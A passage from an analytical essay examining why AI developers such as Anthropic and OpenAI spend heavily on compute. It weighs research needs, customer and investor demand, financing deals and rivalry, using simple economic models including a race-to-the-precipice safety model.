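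The saving may also have been temporary. By one estimate, developers could multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. At that rate, post-training spending of $2 million would grow to $200 million after eight months and $2 billion after a year. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need a larger run than GPT-4.5, though developers rarely publish the figures needed to test this forecast.

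### Why experiments use so much compute

If final training runs don't account for the spending, experiments must. They could plausibly be that expensive because tests on small models can be misleading. A method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and one that looks poor on a small model can turn out to be the better choice on a large one.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two training methods, Plain and Fancy. The table gives each method's avoidable loss at different scales, counting the smallest experiment as one unit of compute. The numbers are invented, but the curves have the same general shape as those in the Hoffmann formula.

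| Compute | Plain | Fancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.397 | 0.417 |
| 100 | 0.315 | 0.316 |
| 10,000 (final run) | 0.199 | 0.182 |

A developer that tested only at the smallest scale would choose Plain and end up with the worse model. One that tested at 1, 10 and 100 units would see the gap closing and could guess that Fancy would win. Those three tests use 111 units for each method, about 1% of the final run. But a developer has many ideas to test, most of which will fail. Testing 100 of them this way uses 11,100 units, more than the final run.

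Chips sit idle during experiments while researchers wait between runs, restart failed jobs and look for bugs, so Denain and Wu think a dollar of research compute often buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final training run. They estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final runs of released models.

How much of this spending is necessary depends on how far developers can trust small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full scale were reliable, a developer could run a thousand of them for the price of one full-sized run. If only tests near full scale are reliable, research also gets more expensive whenever the best models get bigger.

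### Whether researchers can replace chips

A developer short of compute could instead hire more researchers, who would choose their experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They used 27 observations, each covering one developer in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

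They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, between compute and researchers. When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising developer increases its compute per researcher by σ%. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a developer can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits research however much there is of the other.

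Whitfill and Wu estimated σ under two assumptions about what compute contributes to research:

- In the *raw compute* model, what matters is the total amount of research compute. This gave σ = 2.58, so compute and researchers are strong substitutes.
- In the *frontier experiments* model, what matters is how many experiments a developer can run near the scale of its largest models. This gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

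The two values of σ imply very different results. Suppose a developer increases its research workforce a hundredfold but buys no more chips, and that compute and labour have equal weight in the equation. Its effective research effort rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if σ is zero.

The two models disagree because of how prices changed. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and developers shifted their spending towards it, as one would expect if compute and labor are substitutes. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Developers still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if they had no alternative.

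I would not put much weight on either number, and the paper is cautious about both. The biggest problem is the lack of real data on research compute. A press report gave OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute as a third of its spending on training, and the paper applies that ratio to every developer in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which the paper says could make the frontier experiments estimate badly wrong. It also puts nearly the same quantity on both sides of the frontier experiments model's equation, so the result depends heavily on how headcounts moved. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages are guesses from job advertisements and salary websites.

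The raw compute estimate is also less reliable than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ came out at 0.89 instead of 2.58. A value below 1 indicates complements, but 0.89 is too close to 1 to distinguish complements from substitutes. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried.

The study doesn't settle whether compute limits AI research, but it shows that the answer depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to large ones. If they are, developers buy compute mainly because it is cheap relative to researchers, and they could manage with less. If they aren't, developers have much less room to cut back, and the amount of compute they need grows with the size of the best models.

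### When inference becomes research

The paper's data stop in 2024, and it assumes that AI had contributed no research labour up to then. That assumption, which the paper describes as very defensible through 2023 and borderline for 2024, would be a bad one now.

Once an AI system can do a researcher's work, compute buys labour as well as experiments. Whitfill and Wu write the total research workforce as

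L = H + A × K ÷ c

Here the letters have different meanings from those in the scaling law. L is total research labour, H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute available for inference, A is the efficiency of the software, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. If a developer sets aside 100,000 chips to run AI researchers and each one needs ten chips, it has the equivalent of 10,000 extra researchers. If better software halves the number of chips each one needs, the developer has the equivalent of 20,000 without buying more chips.

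Chan and colleagues describe how AI could take part at every stage of research: proposing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Coding was well ahead of the other stages when they wrote in March 2026, and half of the new code at Google was AI-generated. There were early results at other stages too. In one experiment they cite, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, had already found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

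Developers are basing their plans on this. Mowshowitz reads it as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and Hobart considers Anthropic's own staff the most important early users of its coding products.

This argument seems to support the research explanation whichever estimate of σ is right. If labour can replace experiments, a developer should buy chips to run more AI researchers. If it can't, the developer also needs chips for all the experiments those researchers propose. But in the second case, adding researchers without adding experiments soon stops helping. Whitfill and Wu show that explosive progress would then be possible only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed human staff would eventually achieve it too, a condition they find fairly implausible.

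The automation that makes compute more useful for research also makes each chip do more, as in the example where better software doubled the workforce at no extra cost. A developer with a fixed research goal could therefore buy less compute. Developers are buying more, which suggests that their goals are growing along with their research capacity.

### The argument from safety

Anthropic also wants compute because it believes that safety researchers need to work on frontier models. In a 2023 essay, it gave four grounds for this belief and described it as a major reason for the company's existence.

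- Many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles.
- Researchers need to know how safety methods change as models grow, because their concern is with future models.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models.

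*The Checklist*, an essay written from inside Anthropic, says the company's safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. It lists failing to find enough compute among the ways to lose that access, alongside botching a major training run. Building advanced AI is also part of the company's legal purpose, which its prospectus describes as a public benefit: "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The company must balance that purpose against its shareholders' financial interests.

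I find the four grounds fairly convincing as reasons to study frontier models, much less convincing as reasons to build them, and less still as reasons to build them at any particular speed. A researcher could in principle study a model that someone else had trained. Anthropic answers that safety work also needs an organisation that can put the results into real systems quickly. This is a reasonable argument for having a capable model, but it gives little reason for having the largest budget.

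A company can have a strong model for safety research without selling it, as Anthropic did for a time. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

If the worst dangers appear suddenly and only in very large models, training one to study it may itself create the danger. Anthropic acknowledged this risk and called its strategy a balancing act. It also said that if safety turned out to be close to unsolvable, the right response might be to halt AI progress while safety research continued. The safety argument therefore supports buying more compute only if making AI safe is hard enough to require studying frontier models, but not so hard that building them is reckless.

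### Who sets the deadline

Developers need compute for some purpose and by some date, and the date greatly affects the cost. A research programme that would take a million chips one year could also be done with 250,000 chips in four years, at a quarter of the annual cost. The total cost would probably be lower too, because chips deliver more computing per dollar each year. At the recent improvement rate of 30% a year, postponing a programme by two years would cut its cost by about 41%.

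When a developer says it needs a million chips, it means it needs the results next year. Some reasons for this hurry come from the research itself. If AI helps cure diseases, finding a cure earlier saves lives. Research also happens in sequence, since each experiment determines which one is worth doing next, and a developer with more chips finishes each step sooner. These reasons might make a developer impatient even if it had no competitors.

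But where there is evidence about what sets labs' deadlines, it mostly points to outside pressure. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI cut short its work on GPT-5 because competitors threatened its revenue. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take place "over centuries rather than years or decades", but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it expected rather than the ones it hoped for. It is multiplying its compute fourfold a year despite that possible preference, so the needs of its research have not set its timetable.

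Defenders of the research explanation can accept that rivalry affects how fast developers buy compute, and reply that it does so only because compute improves models. If larger experiments stopped working, a rational developer wouldn't pay for them, however strong the competition. I think that's correct, and it means that research is a real cause of the spending. But it explains why developers want chips at all much better than it explains why they want this many this year.

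### When cheaper methods catch up

The other difficulty is that expensive results become cheaper to achieve. For example, the reasoning techniques behind GPT-5 matched the performance of a much larger pre-training run at about a tenth of the cost. Competitors can save even more because they don't have to repeat the leaders' failures. Denain and Wu explain that competitors can read what the leaders publish, pick up rumours, study how a leading model behaves or train on its output. Just knowing that something is possible sometimes helps. If a rival can have nearly the same model a few months later for a fraction of the price, it is hard to see in what sense the original spending was needed.

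One reply is that the cheap method would not exist unless somebody had done the expensive research first. In the example of Plain and Fancy, a follower that hears that Fancy works can skip the other 99 ideas only because the leader paid to test them.

A second reply is that developers can reinvest the compute they save. A method that gives the same result with a tenth of the compute will often give a better result with the full amount, so efficiency gives a developer more reason to buy chips. OpenAI's growing research budget fits this. The argument has limits because new methods don't always scale up straight away. For example, OpenAI probably couldn't apply one at full size in time for GPT-5.

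There is limited evidence on how cheaply followers catch up. If they skip most of the exploration, a larger share of their research compute should go to final runs. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI's share, 9.6%, with those of two much smaller Chinese developers. MiniMax's 22.6% fits the prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't clearly do so. MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without its video models, although that adjustment understates the true share. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, which would be a cheap way to learn from a leader. Denain and Wu call the results inconclusive because they cover only three companies and have wide margins of error.

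MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai spent at least $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. The two smaller spenders were behind the frontier, so they were not getting the same results for less money. But if followers can close most of the gap within months, much of what the leader's extra spending buys is a head start, and its value depends on what customers will pay to have the best model a few months early.

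## The case that customers and investors drive the spending

A few months' head start is worth a lot if customers will pay for the best model, and so far they have. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines the annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Very few technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue grow by even 100% a year.

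The commercial explanation covers both customer demand and investor funding. If customer demand drives the spending, it should level off soon after sales do. Investors can fund the spending for years without enough customers, or stop while sales are still rising.

The best evidence that customers drive the spending comes from Anthropic's accounts. The company's compute bill was well above its revenue at the end of 2025 but less than half its revenue six months later.

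| Quarter | Revenue | Compute expense | Compute as share of revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $3.0 billion | 145% | $0.69 |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | $1.40 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | $2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | $1.72 |

These figures come from Sacra and Tully, with some subtraction to separate the quarters. They cover all of Anthropic's compute, so since early 2026 customers have been paying for its experiments and training runs as well as their own use. Still, the company made an operating profit in only one of the last seven quarters, the second of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

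OpenAI's customers pay for a smaller part of its costs. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, collected press reports of $6.7 billion of revenue in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. Adjusted operating losses were $10.1 billion and $10.9 billion, so revenue covered about 40% and 48% of adjusted costs.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not directly comparable. When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its share, as You and Bye explain, which makes Anthropic look larger. But the accounting difference would have to account for 42% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue to erase its lead over OpenAI.

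### Customers in the queue

Rationing, like revenue growth, is evidence of customer demand, because it shows that some customers want more than they can get. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's customers ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. Anthropic capped use at peak hours, and OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits. Anthropic also scheduled training around the busiest hours, which means customers and research were competing for the same chips.

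Some of this rationing is weak evidence of demand. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so an extra request costs them nothing and they will nearly always want more. Subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The other 79% came from customers who pay for what they use, so Anthropic loses sales when an outage turns them away.

The shortage seems to extend beyond one company. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an informal model in which global capacity to generate tokens grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. If supply matched demand today, suppliers could meet only 30% to 40% of demand a year from now at the same prices. Chip rental prices rose during 2026, which is consistent with a growing shortage.

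Cloud companies have also sold capacity long before it exists. Cape Fear Advisors put Google's cloud backlog, the orders it has signed but not yet delivered, in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In July 2026 the data centre company TeraWulf disclosed that it had leased Anthropic about 401 megawatts in Kentucky for 20 years, with delivery in late 2027 and early 2028.

These advance sales are weaker evidence of demand from final customers than they appear, because many of the buyers are developers. According to Sacra, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases at the end of September. Anthropic owed its own suppliers about five times as much over the next 12 months alone. Kahn reported that Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering businesses lower prices for multi-year contracts with minimum payments they can't cancel.

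### How much to order

A developer has to order capacity a year or more before it knows how much its customers will want. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

Suppose a unit of capacity costs 1 and earns 2 if a customer uses it, and nothing otherwise. A developer that has already ordered enough for its median forecast has an even chance of selling the next unit. That unit would earn 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average, which only covers its cost, so the developer should not order more.

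Now suppose researchers can use any capacity that customers don't, and that this use is worth 0.5 per unit. Ordering too much now loses 0.5 per unit instead of 1. The developer should order more, up to this percentile of its forecast:

percentile = (earnings − cost) ÷ (earnings − value if unsold)

This gives (2 − 1) ÷ (2 − 0.5), or the 67th percentile. At that point the next unit has a one-in-three chance of earning 2 and a two-in-three chance of being worth 0.5, which again averages 1.

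Two other changes matter in practice. A developer that runs short may be able to rent capacity late at a higher price, which makes a small order safer. Or the customers it turns away may leave for good, which makes a small order more dangerous. The last column shows the order for an invented forecast with a median of 100 units. (It is log-normal with a standard deviation of 0.8, so demand could be far above the median.)

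| Situation | Percentile | Order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsold capacity is worthless | 50th | 100 |
| Unsold capacity is worth 0.5 to research | 67th | 141 |
| Unsold capacity is worthless, but late capacity is available at 1.5 | 33rd | 71 |
| Unsold capacity is worth 0.5, and each shortfall also loses 1 of later business | 80th | 196 |

The orders range from 71 to 196 units for the same forecast. Two companies that agree about demand can therefore reasonably place orders that differ by a factor of nearly three. The table also shows why the research and commercial explanations are hard to separate, because a developer with useful experiments waiting can justify ordering more for its customers.

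Anthropic earned about $2 per dollar of compute in the second quarter, as in the example, but that is an average over all its compute. The formula uses the revenue from one more unit of capacity for serving customers. Kahn reported that Anthropic's cost of revenue was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of about $16.3 billion. That is nearly $7 for every dollar spent on serving customers, which would justify ordering for the 85th percentile even if unsold capacity were worthless. The revenue from each extra dollar spent is probably lower, because the next customer is likely to pay less than the average one and extra supply pushes prices down.

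The formula also gives every dollar of loss the same weight, but a company that could go bankrupt has to give more weight to losses large enough to ruin it. Suppose a developer with $10 billion of revenue expects it to grow tenfold and orders $50 billion of compute for the next year. If revenue only triples, the developer has $30 billion to pay a $50 billion bill and could be ruined, even though such growth would be extraordinary for almost any other business.

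### Amodei's caution and OpenAI's bet

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in public for several months. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that he told a conference in December 2025 that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. In February he told an interviewer that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its rivals, and that some of them seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". Axios reported that he sees "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute and would rather lose customers for a while.

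OpenAI argued the opposite in an April 2026 memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". It said that compute now limited what a company could offer its customers. OpenAI had found more than 8 gigawatts of capacity and planned to reach 30 by 2030, while it expected Anthropic to have only 7 or 8 by the end of 2027. It said more capacity would also let it serve hundreds of millions of ordinary users and be more generous to software developers.

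Both companies had reasons to talk this way. OpenAI was addressing the people it wanted to fund its spending, and Anthropic needed to explain why it had less compute.

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026, despite the limits and outages, and overtook OpenAI's for the first time. OpenAI had more capacity but its revenue grew only 18%, so a lack of chips probably wasn't holding back its sales that quarter.

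OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% in the third quarter, slightly faster than Anthropic's 47%. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents. Plentiful capacity would have made the price cuts easier to offer. Anthropic, by contrast, had to buy $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute, and its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

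Caution did cost Anthropic money, as Kim had predicted in the spring, but the amount seems to have been bearable. If short-term compute cost twice as much, as assumed earlier, Anthropic overpaid by $2.5 billion in the quarter. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss over the same three months was more than four times that, though only part of that loss can have come from ordering heavily.

Investors were more receptive to Anthropic, which raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, when American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). OpenAI postponed its own listing until 2027.

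By then, Anthropic had stopped ordering cautiously. Its compute commitments had grown from roughly $100 billion at the end of 2025 to about $900 billion. It had much more revenue and cash to support them, so Amodei's calculations may have justified larger orders. But customers had forced the change, because the company had run short of compute when it tried ordering less.

The year's results don't isolate the effect of either policy, because the models changed too. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter largely to customers liking its models less and to the strength of OpenAI's. On that view, the amount of compute ordered mattered less than the models that ran on it.

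### Paying before the customers arrive

When a company's capital expenditure exceeds the cash from its operations, it has to use savings, borrow, or sell shares. Anthropic appears to be far from that point. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.93 billion, about eight times its capital expenditure, and Mowshowitz calculated that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

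The accounts look so healthy partly because other companies borrow the money and own the equipment. In November 2025, with annualised revenue below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. The largest part pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, and works like this:

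1. Anthropic agrees to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows $34.5 billion from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic.
3. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so that the debt never gets far ahead of the collateral.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the lenders.
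5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, the chip company that supplies the systems, can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. It then covers any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

Broadcom's promise makes the debt cheaper. Lenders charged 5.75% on a $24 billion portion that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. On $24 billion, the difference comes to $660 million a year. The promise saves at most that much, because the lenders without Broadcom's support are also repaid last and would have charged more anyway.

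Another $15.2 billion of debt finances five data centres for the same plan. Anthropic rents the space through Fluidstack, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York, lenders still charge 7.75% interest. Epoch AI thinks they are worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's support.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to slow frontier compute in the near term, and the amounts raised support this. These amounts are weaker evidence that lenders trust demand for AI, because 87% of the money for the chips came with Broadcom's support. That share depended partly on trust in Broadcom, an older company with many other customers.

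Contracts of this kind also create pressure to raise revenue. Kahn reported that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It owes an average of about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. To keep compute between 48% and 58% of revenue, as in its last two quarters, it would need revenue of $200 billion to $245 billion a year. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue was $80 billion at the end of October 2026, so revenue would have to grow by roughly 45% to 55% a year. That is far slower than in 2026, but Anthropic has warned investors that its revenue may not grow at all.

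Anthropic's compute commitments due before 2031 are about $450 billion, less than some investors had expected. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook would have cut his valuation of the company from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on compute by then without enough revenue, MarketWatch reported. That cut would have been only 11%, so investors were giving the company little reason to spend less.

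### How money goes round in a circle

Some of the investors are also suppliers, which can raise spending above what final customers support. As a simplified example, suppose a developer's customers pay it $10 billion a year, and it spends all of that with one cloud company.

1. The cloud company buys $10 billion of new shares in the developer.
2. The developer spends that money on the same company's cloud. The cloud company's sales double to $20 billion, but final customers are still paying only $10 billion.
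3. The cloud company points to the larger sales and borrows money to build more data centres.
4. The developer uses the extra compute to build a better model, and other investors bid up its shares. The cloud company records the rise in its stake as profit, which makes its next investment easier to justify.

Suppose the better model then brings in $20 billion a year from customers. The developer can pay for all its compute without further help, and the circular financing has done no harm. The cloud company has made an ordinary early investment in a customer that grew.

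But if customers pay only $12 billion, the developer is $8 billion short. The cloud company can invest again and postpone the problem. Otherwise it loses $8 billion of sales while its shares in the developer lose value, and it still has to repay the debt on buildings it can't fill. PitchBook (2026) describes a similar risk for a developer. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders and also its largest sources of revenue, so if either pulled back, Anthropic would lose capital and sales together.

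Real deals are usually less circular than this because the supplier's investment covers only part of what the developer buys. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and had an option to invest up to $5 billion more, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Press reports put Anthropic's agreement to use Amazon's chips at close to $100 billion. Even if Anthropic spent all $13 billion with Amazon, the remaining $87 billion or so would have to come from customers or other investors.

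Other parts of the Amazon deal resemble the simplified case. Amazon agreed to lend to Anthropic as it delivers compute, so the credit grows with Anthropic's purchases. Amazon also recorded a paper gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, more than its whole investment in Anthropic, and most of that gain came from its Anthropic shares.

A circular deal is most likely to be harmless if the developer's customers already cover its costs, if other tenants would take the capacity, and if investors with nothing to sell to the developer are buying its shares at the same price. By late 2026 Anthropic's customers covered its compute costs but not its total costs, and its sale of shares to the public met the condition about investors. Whether other tenants would take the capacity is untested, and a fall in demand large enough to hurt Anthropic would probably hurt them too.

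### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show that it depended heavily on investors. Cape Fear Advisors puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, leaving an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

Roughly half of OpenAI's costs (about $17 billion) went to its shareholder Microsoft. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million for its products, and SoftBank, another investor, paid $867 million. Together they supplied 9% of OpenAI's revenue. Other customers paid about $11.9 billion, enough to cover 35% of its costs.

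The net loss was much larger, at $60.4 billion, but most of the extra $40 billion or so is unrelated to compute. When a company becomes more valuable, accounting rules can require it to record a loss on notes and shares it has promised to investors on fixed terms, even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic recorded $94 billion of similar charges in the first nine months of 2026.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have funded its 2025 spending from revenue alone, and Anthropic's compute alone cost more than its revenue. The investor half of the explanation is therefore right for 2025, because both companies would have had to spend much less if investors had refused to fund their losses. By the second half of 2026, OpenAI still depended on investors, but Anthropic's customers were paying for its compute.

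The accounts give much less support to the idea that circular deals created an illusion of demand. Even without the two investors' purchases, OpenAI had nearly $12 billion of revenue. Money from these deals mattered more in helping OpenAI buy compute that its revenue from customers could not yet cover.

### Complaints about cost

Customers must keep buying to justify all this capacity, and many complain about the price. In early June 2026, hours after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* also reports that 40% of the nearly 1,000 companies in a survey by the consultancy Bain said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%.

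A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is second-hand, but the sum would equal 4% of Anthropic's revenue for the whole second quarter. Money that customers spend by accident is poor evidence of what they think the product is worth.

Customers can also leave. The coding company Cursor has built one of its own models on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. The threat of losing customers helps keep prices down. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of the third quarter's total.

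Supporters of the commercial explanation can answer most of this from the same accounts. According to Sacra, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Customers can complain about the price and still decide that the product is worth it. The Bain survey doesn't measure that decision well, because a business may buy AI to produce more, even if its costs don't fall.

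The price of AI is also falling, and Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that it drops 13-fold a year. If a company's bill rises ninefold while prices fall 13-fold, the company is using about 117 times as much AI. Customers in that position may be complaining more about how much AI they use than about the price of each request.

It is harder to tell whether demand from the companies' customers will grow fast enough for everything now under construction. You and Bye cite an estimate from Exponential View that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year. The four cloud giants will have spent about $1.4 trillion on capital expenditure from 2024 to 2026. In the earlier example, a $44 billion data centre cost $8 billion a year to own and run, before interest and profit. At that rate, $1.4 trillion of assets would cost about $255 billion a year.

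AI revenue doesn't yet cover all of that spending, but it doesn't have to, because a good part of the capacity runs advertising systems and ordinary cloud services, and some of it is still under construction. The gap will disappear if AI revenue triples again within a year. If it grows by only a third, the cloud companies will have added perhaps another trillion dollars of assets, costing some $180 billion a year, while new AI revenue will be much less than that.

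Whether the industry is overinvesting therefore depends on growth over the next year or two. You and Bye point out that revenue also jumped after ChatGPT's launch, growing more than tenfold in 2023, and then slowed to threefold growth in 2024. Coding agents may have caused a similar jump that is now fading. But You and Bye think that if combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models stop improving, because many potential customers will still not have adopted it.

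The commercial explanation could still be right even if companies turn out to have overinvested. A newsvendor who orders enough papers to meet the 67th percentile of demand will have some left over two times out of three, and was still right to order them. To show that companies had made a mistake, we would need evidence that their forecasts were poor, for example that they kept ordering compute after their own customers had begun to cut back.

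### Compute that no customer uses

A more basic objection is that most of the compute goes to research rather than serving customers, as OpenAI's did in 2024. If developers were only meeting demand for answers from Claude or ChatGPT, they would have needed far fewer chips. If Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving its customers in the first half of 2026, it could have kept most of its $16.3 billion of revenue as profit by giving up research.

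The usual reply is that research is part of the cost of having customers. Businesses often use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Sacra describes them moving work to whichever is better at a particular task, then moving it back after the next release. A developer that stopped research would be very profitable for a few quarters and then lose its customers. On this view, research compute resembles a drug company's spending on new medicines that patients can't use yet.

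The $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic sought was about 17 times its annualised revenue. That price makes sense only if sales keep growing fast, so investors would be disappointed if Anthropic only sold its existing models for profit. They therefore have more to gain from another year of research than from an early dividend.

This reply works only because customers can switch to another developer. If one company owned the only good model, its customers would stay with last year's version, as they do with plenty of other software, and it could spread its research over more years. Developers need capacity to sell to customers, and investors let them pay for it early, but how quickly a model loses its value depends on what other developers release.

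## The case that rivalry drives the spending

A developer whose rivals keep releasing better models has to spend just to keep the customers it already has. People who think rivalry drives the spending argue that much of the money goes toward ranking above rivals. If every developer halved its research, each would keep roughly the same position and they would all save money. But none can safely do this alone, because the others would pull ahead.

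### A contest for a trillion dollars

Economists often describe this situation with a contest model. Each of n firms spends some money, and its chance of winning a prize equals its share of the total spending. The losers get nothing back. If the prize is worth V, a firm that spends x while its rivals together spend Y has

expected profit = V × x ÷ (x + Y) − x

The firm keeps adding money until the last dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly one dollar, which happens when V × Y ÷ (x + Y)² = 1. If the firms are identical, Y is (n − 1) × x, and each one spends

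x = (n − 1) × V ÷ n²

For a prize of $1,000 billion, the results are:

| Firms | Each spends | All spend | Each firm's expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | almost nothing | almost nothing | about $1,000 billion |
| 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| 3 | $222 billion | $667 billion | $111 billion |
| 5 | $160 billion | $800 billion | $40 billion |

If two firms each cut their spending from $250 billion to $25 billion, each would still have an even chance of winning, and its expected profit would rise to $475 billion. But if one firm keeps to $25 billion, the other does best by spending about $133 billion, which gives it an 84% chance of the prize and an expected profit of $709 billion. An agreement to limit spending would therefore need to be enforced.

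The model assumes that the firms choose their spending once, at the same time, and care only about the prize. It also assumes that the size of the prize doesn't depend on how much they spend. The formulas are the same whether one firm wins the whole prize or the firms divide it in proportion to their spending, as they might divide a market.

If rivalry drives the spending, cheaper chips won't reduce it. If chips become 30% more cost-effective, every firm gets 30% more computing for the same money, so no firm's share of the total changes. A developer with a fixed research goal, by contrast, would spend less.

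In the model, if one of five firms drops out, the other four each raise their spending from $160 billion to $188 billion, although the total falls from $800 billion to $750 billion. If one of two firms halves its spending, the other does best to cut its own by only 9%. So a developer that maintains its spending when one rival slows down may still be spending because of rivalry. Firms in the model make large cuts only when nearly all their rivals stop or when a single limit binds everyone.

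The contest model could easily account for the spending so far. The rough estimates given earlier put the compute costs of the five best-resourced developers at about $53 billion in 2025, and the formula predicts that total if the prize is worth $67 billion a year. But nobody can observe the prize, so the model could fit almost any level of spending, and a good fit is weak evidence for it.

### Racing by cutting corners

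*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes a risk of disaster, which the contest model leaves out. It models a race in which teams compete by taking fewer precautions. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

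A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them. Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e ÷ µ.
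3. If the team wins, which happens one time in n, the chance of disaster is higher by ε. The expected cost is ε ÷ n.

The gain and the loss balance when s = µ ÷ (e × n). If µ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level (s) of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, while five still run a 60% risk.

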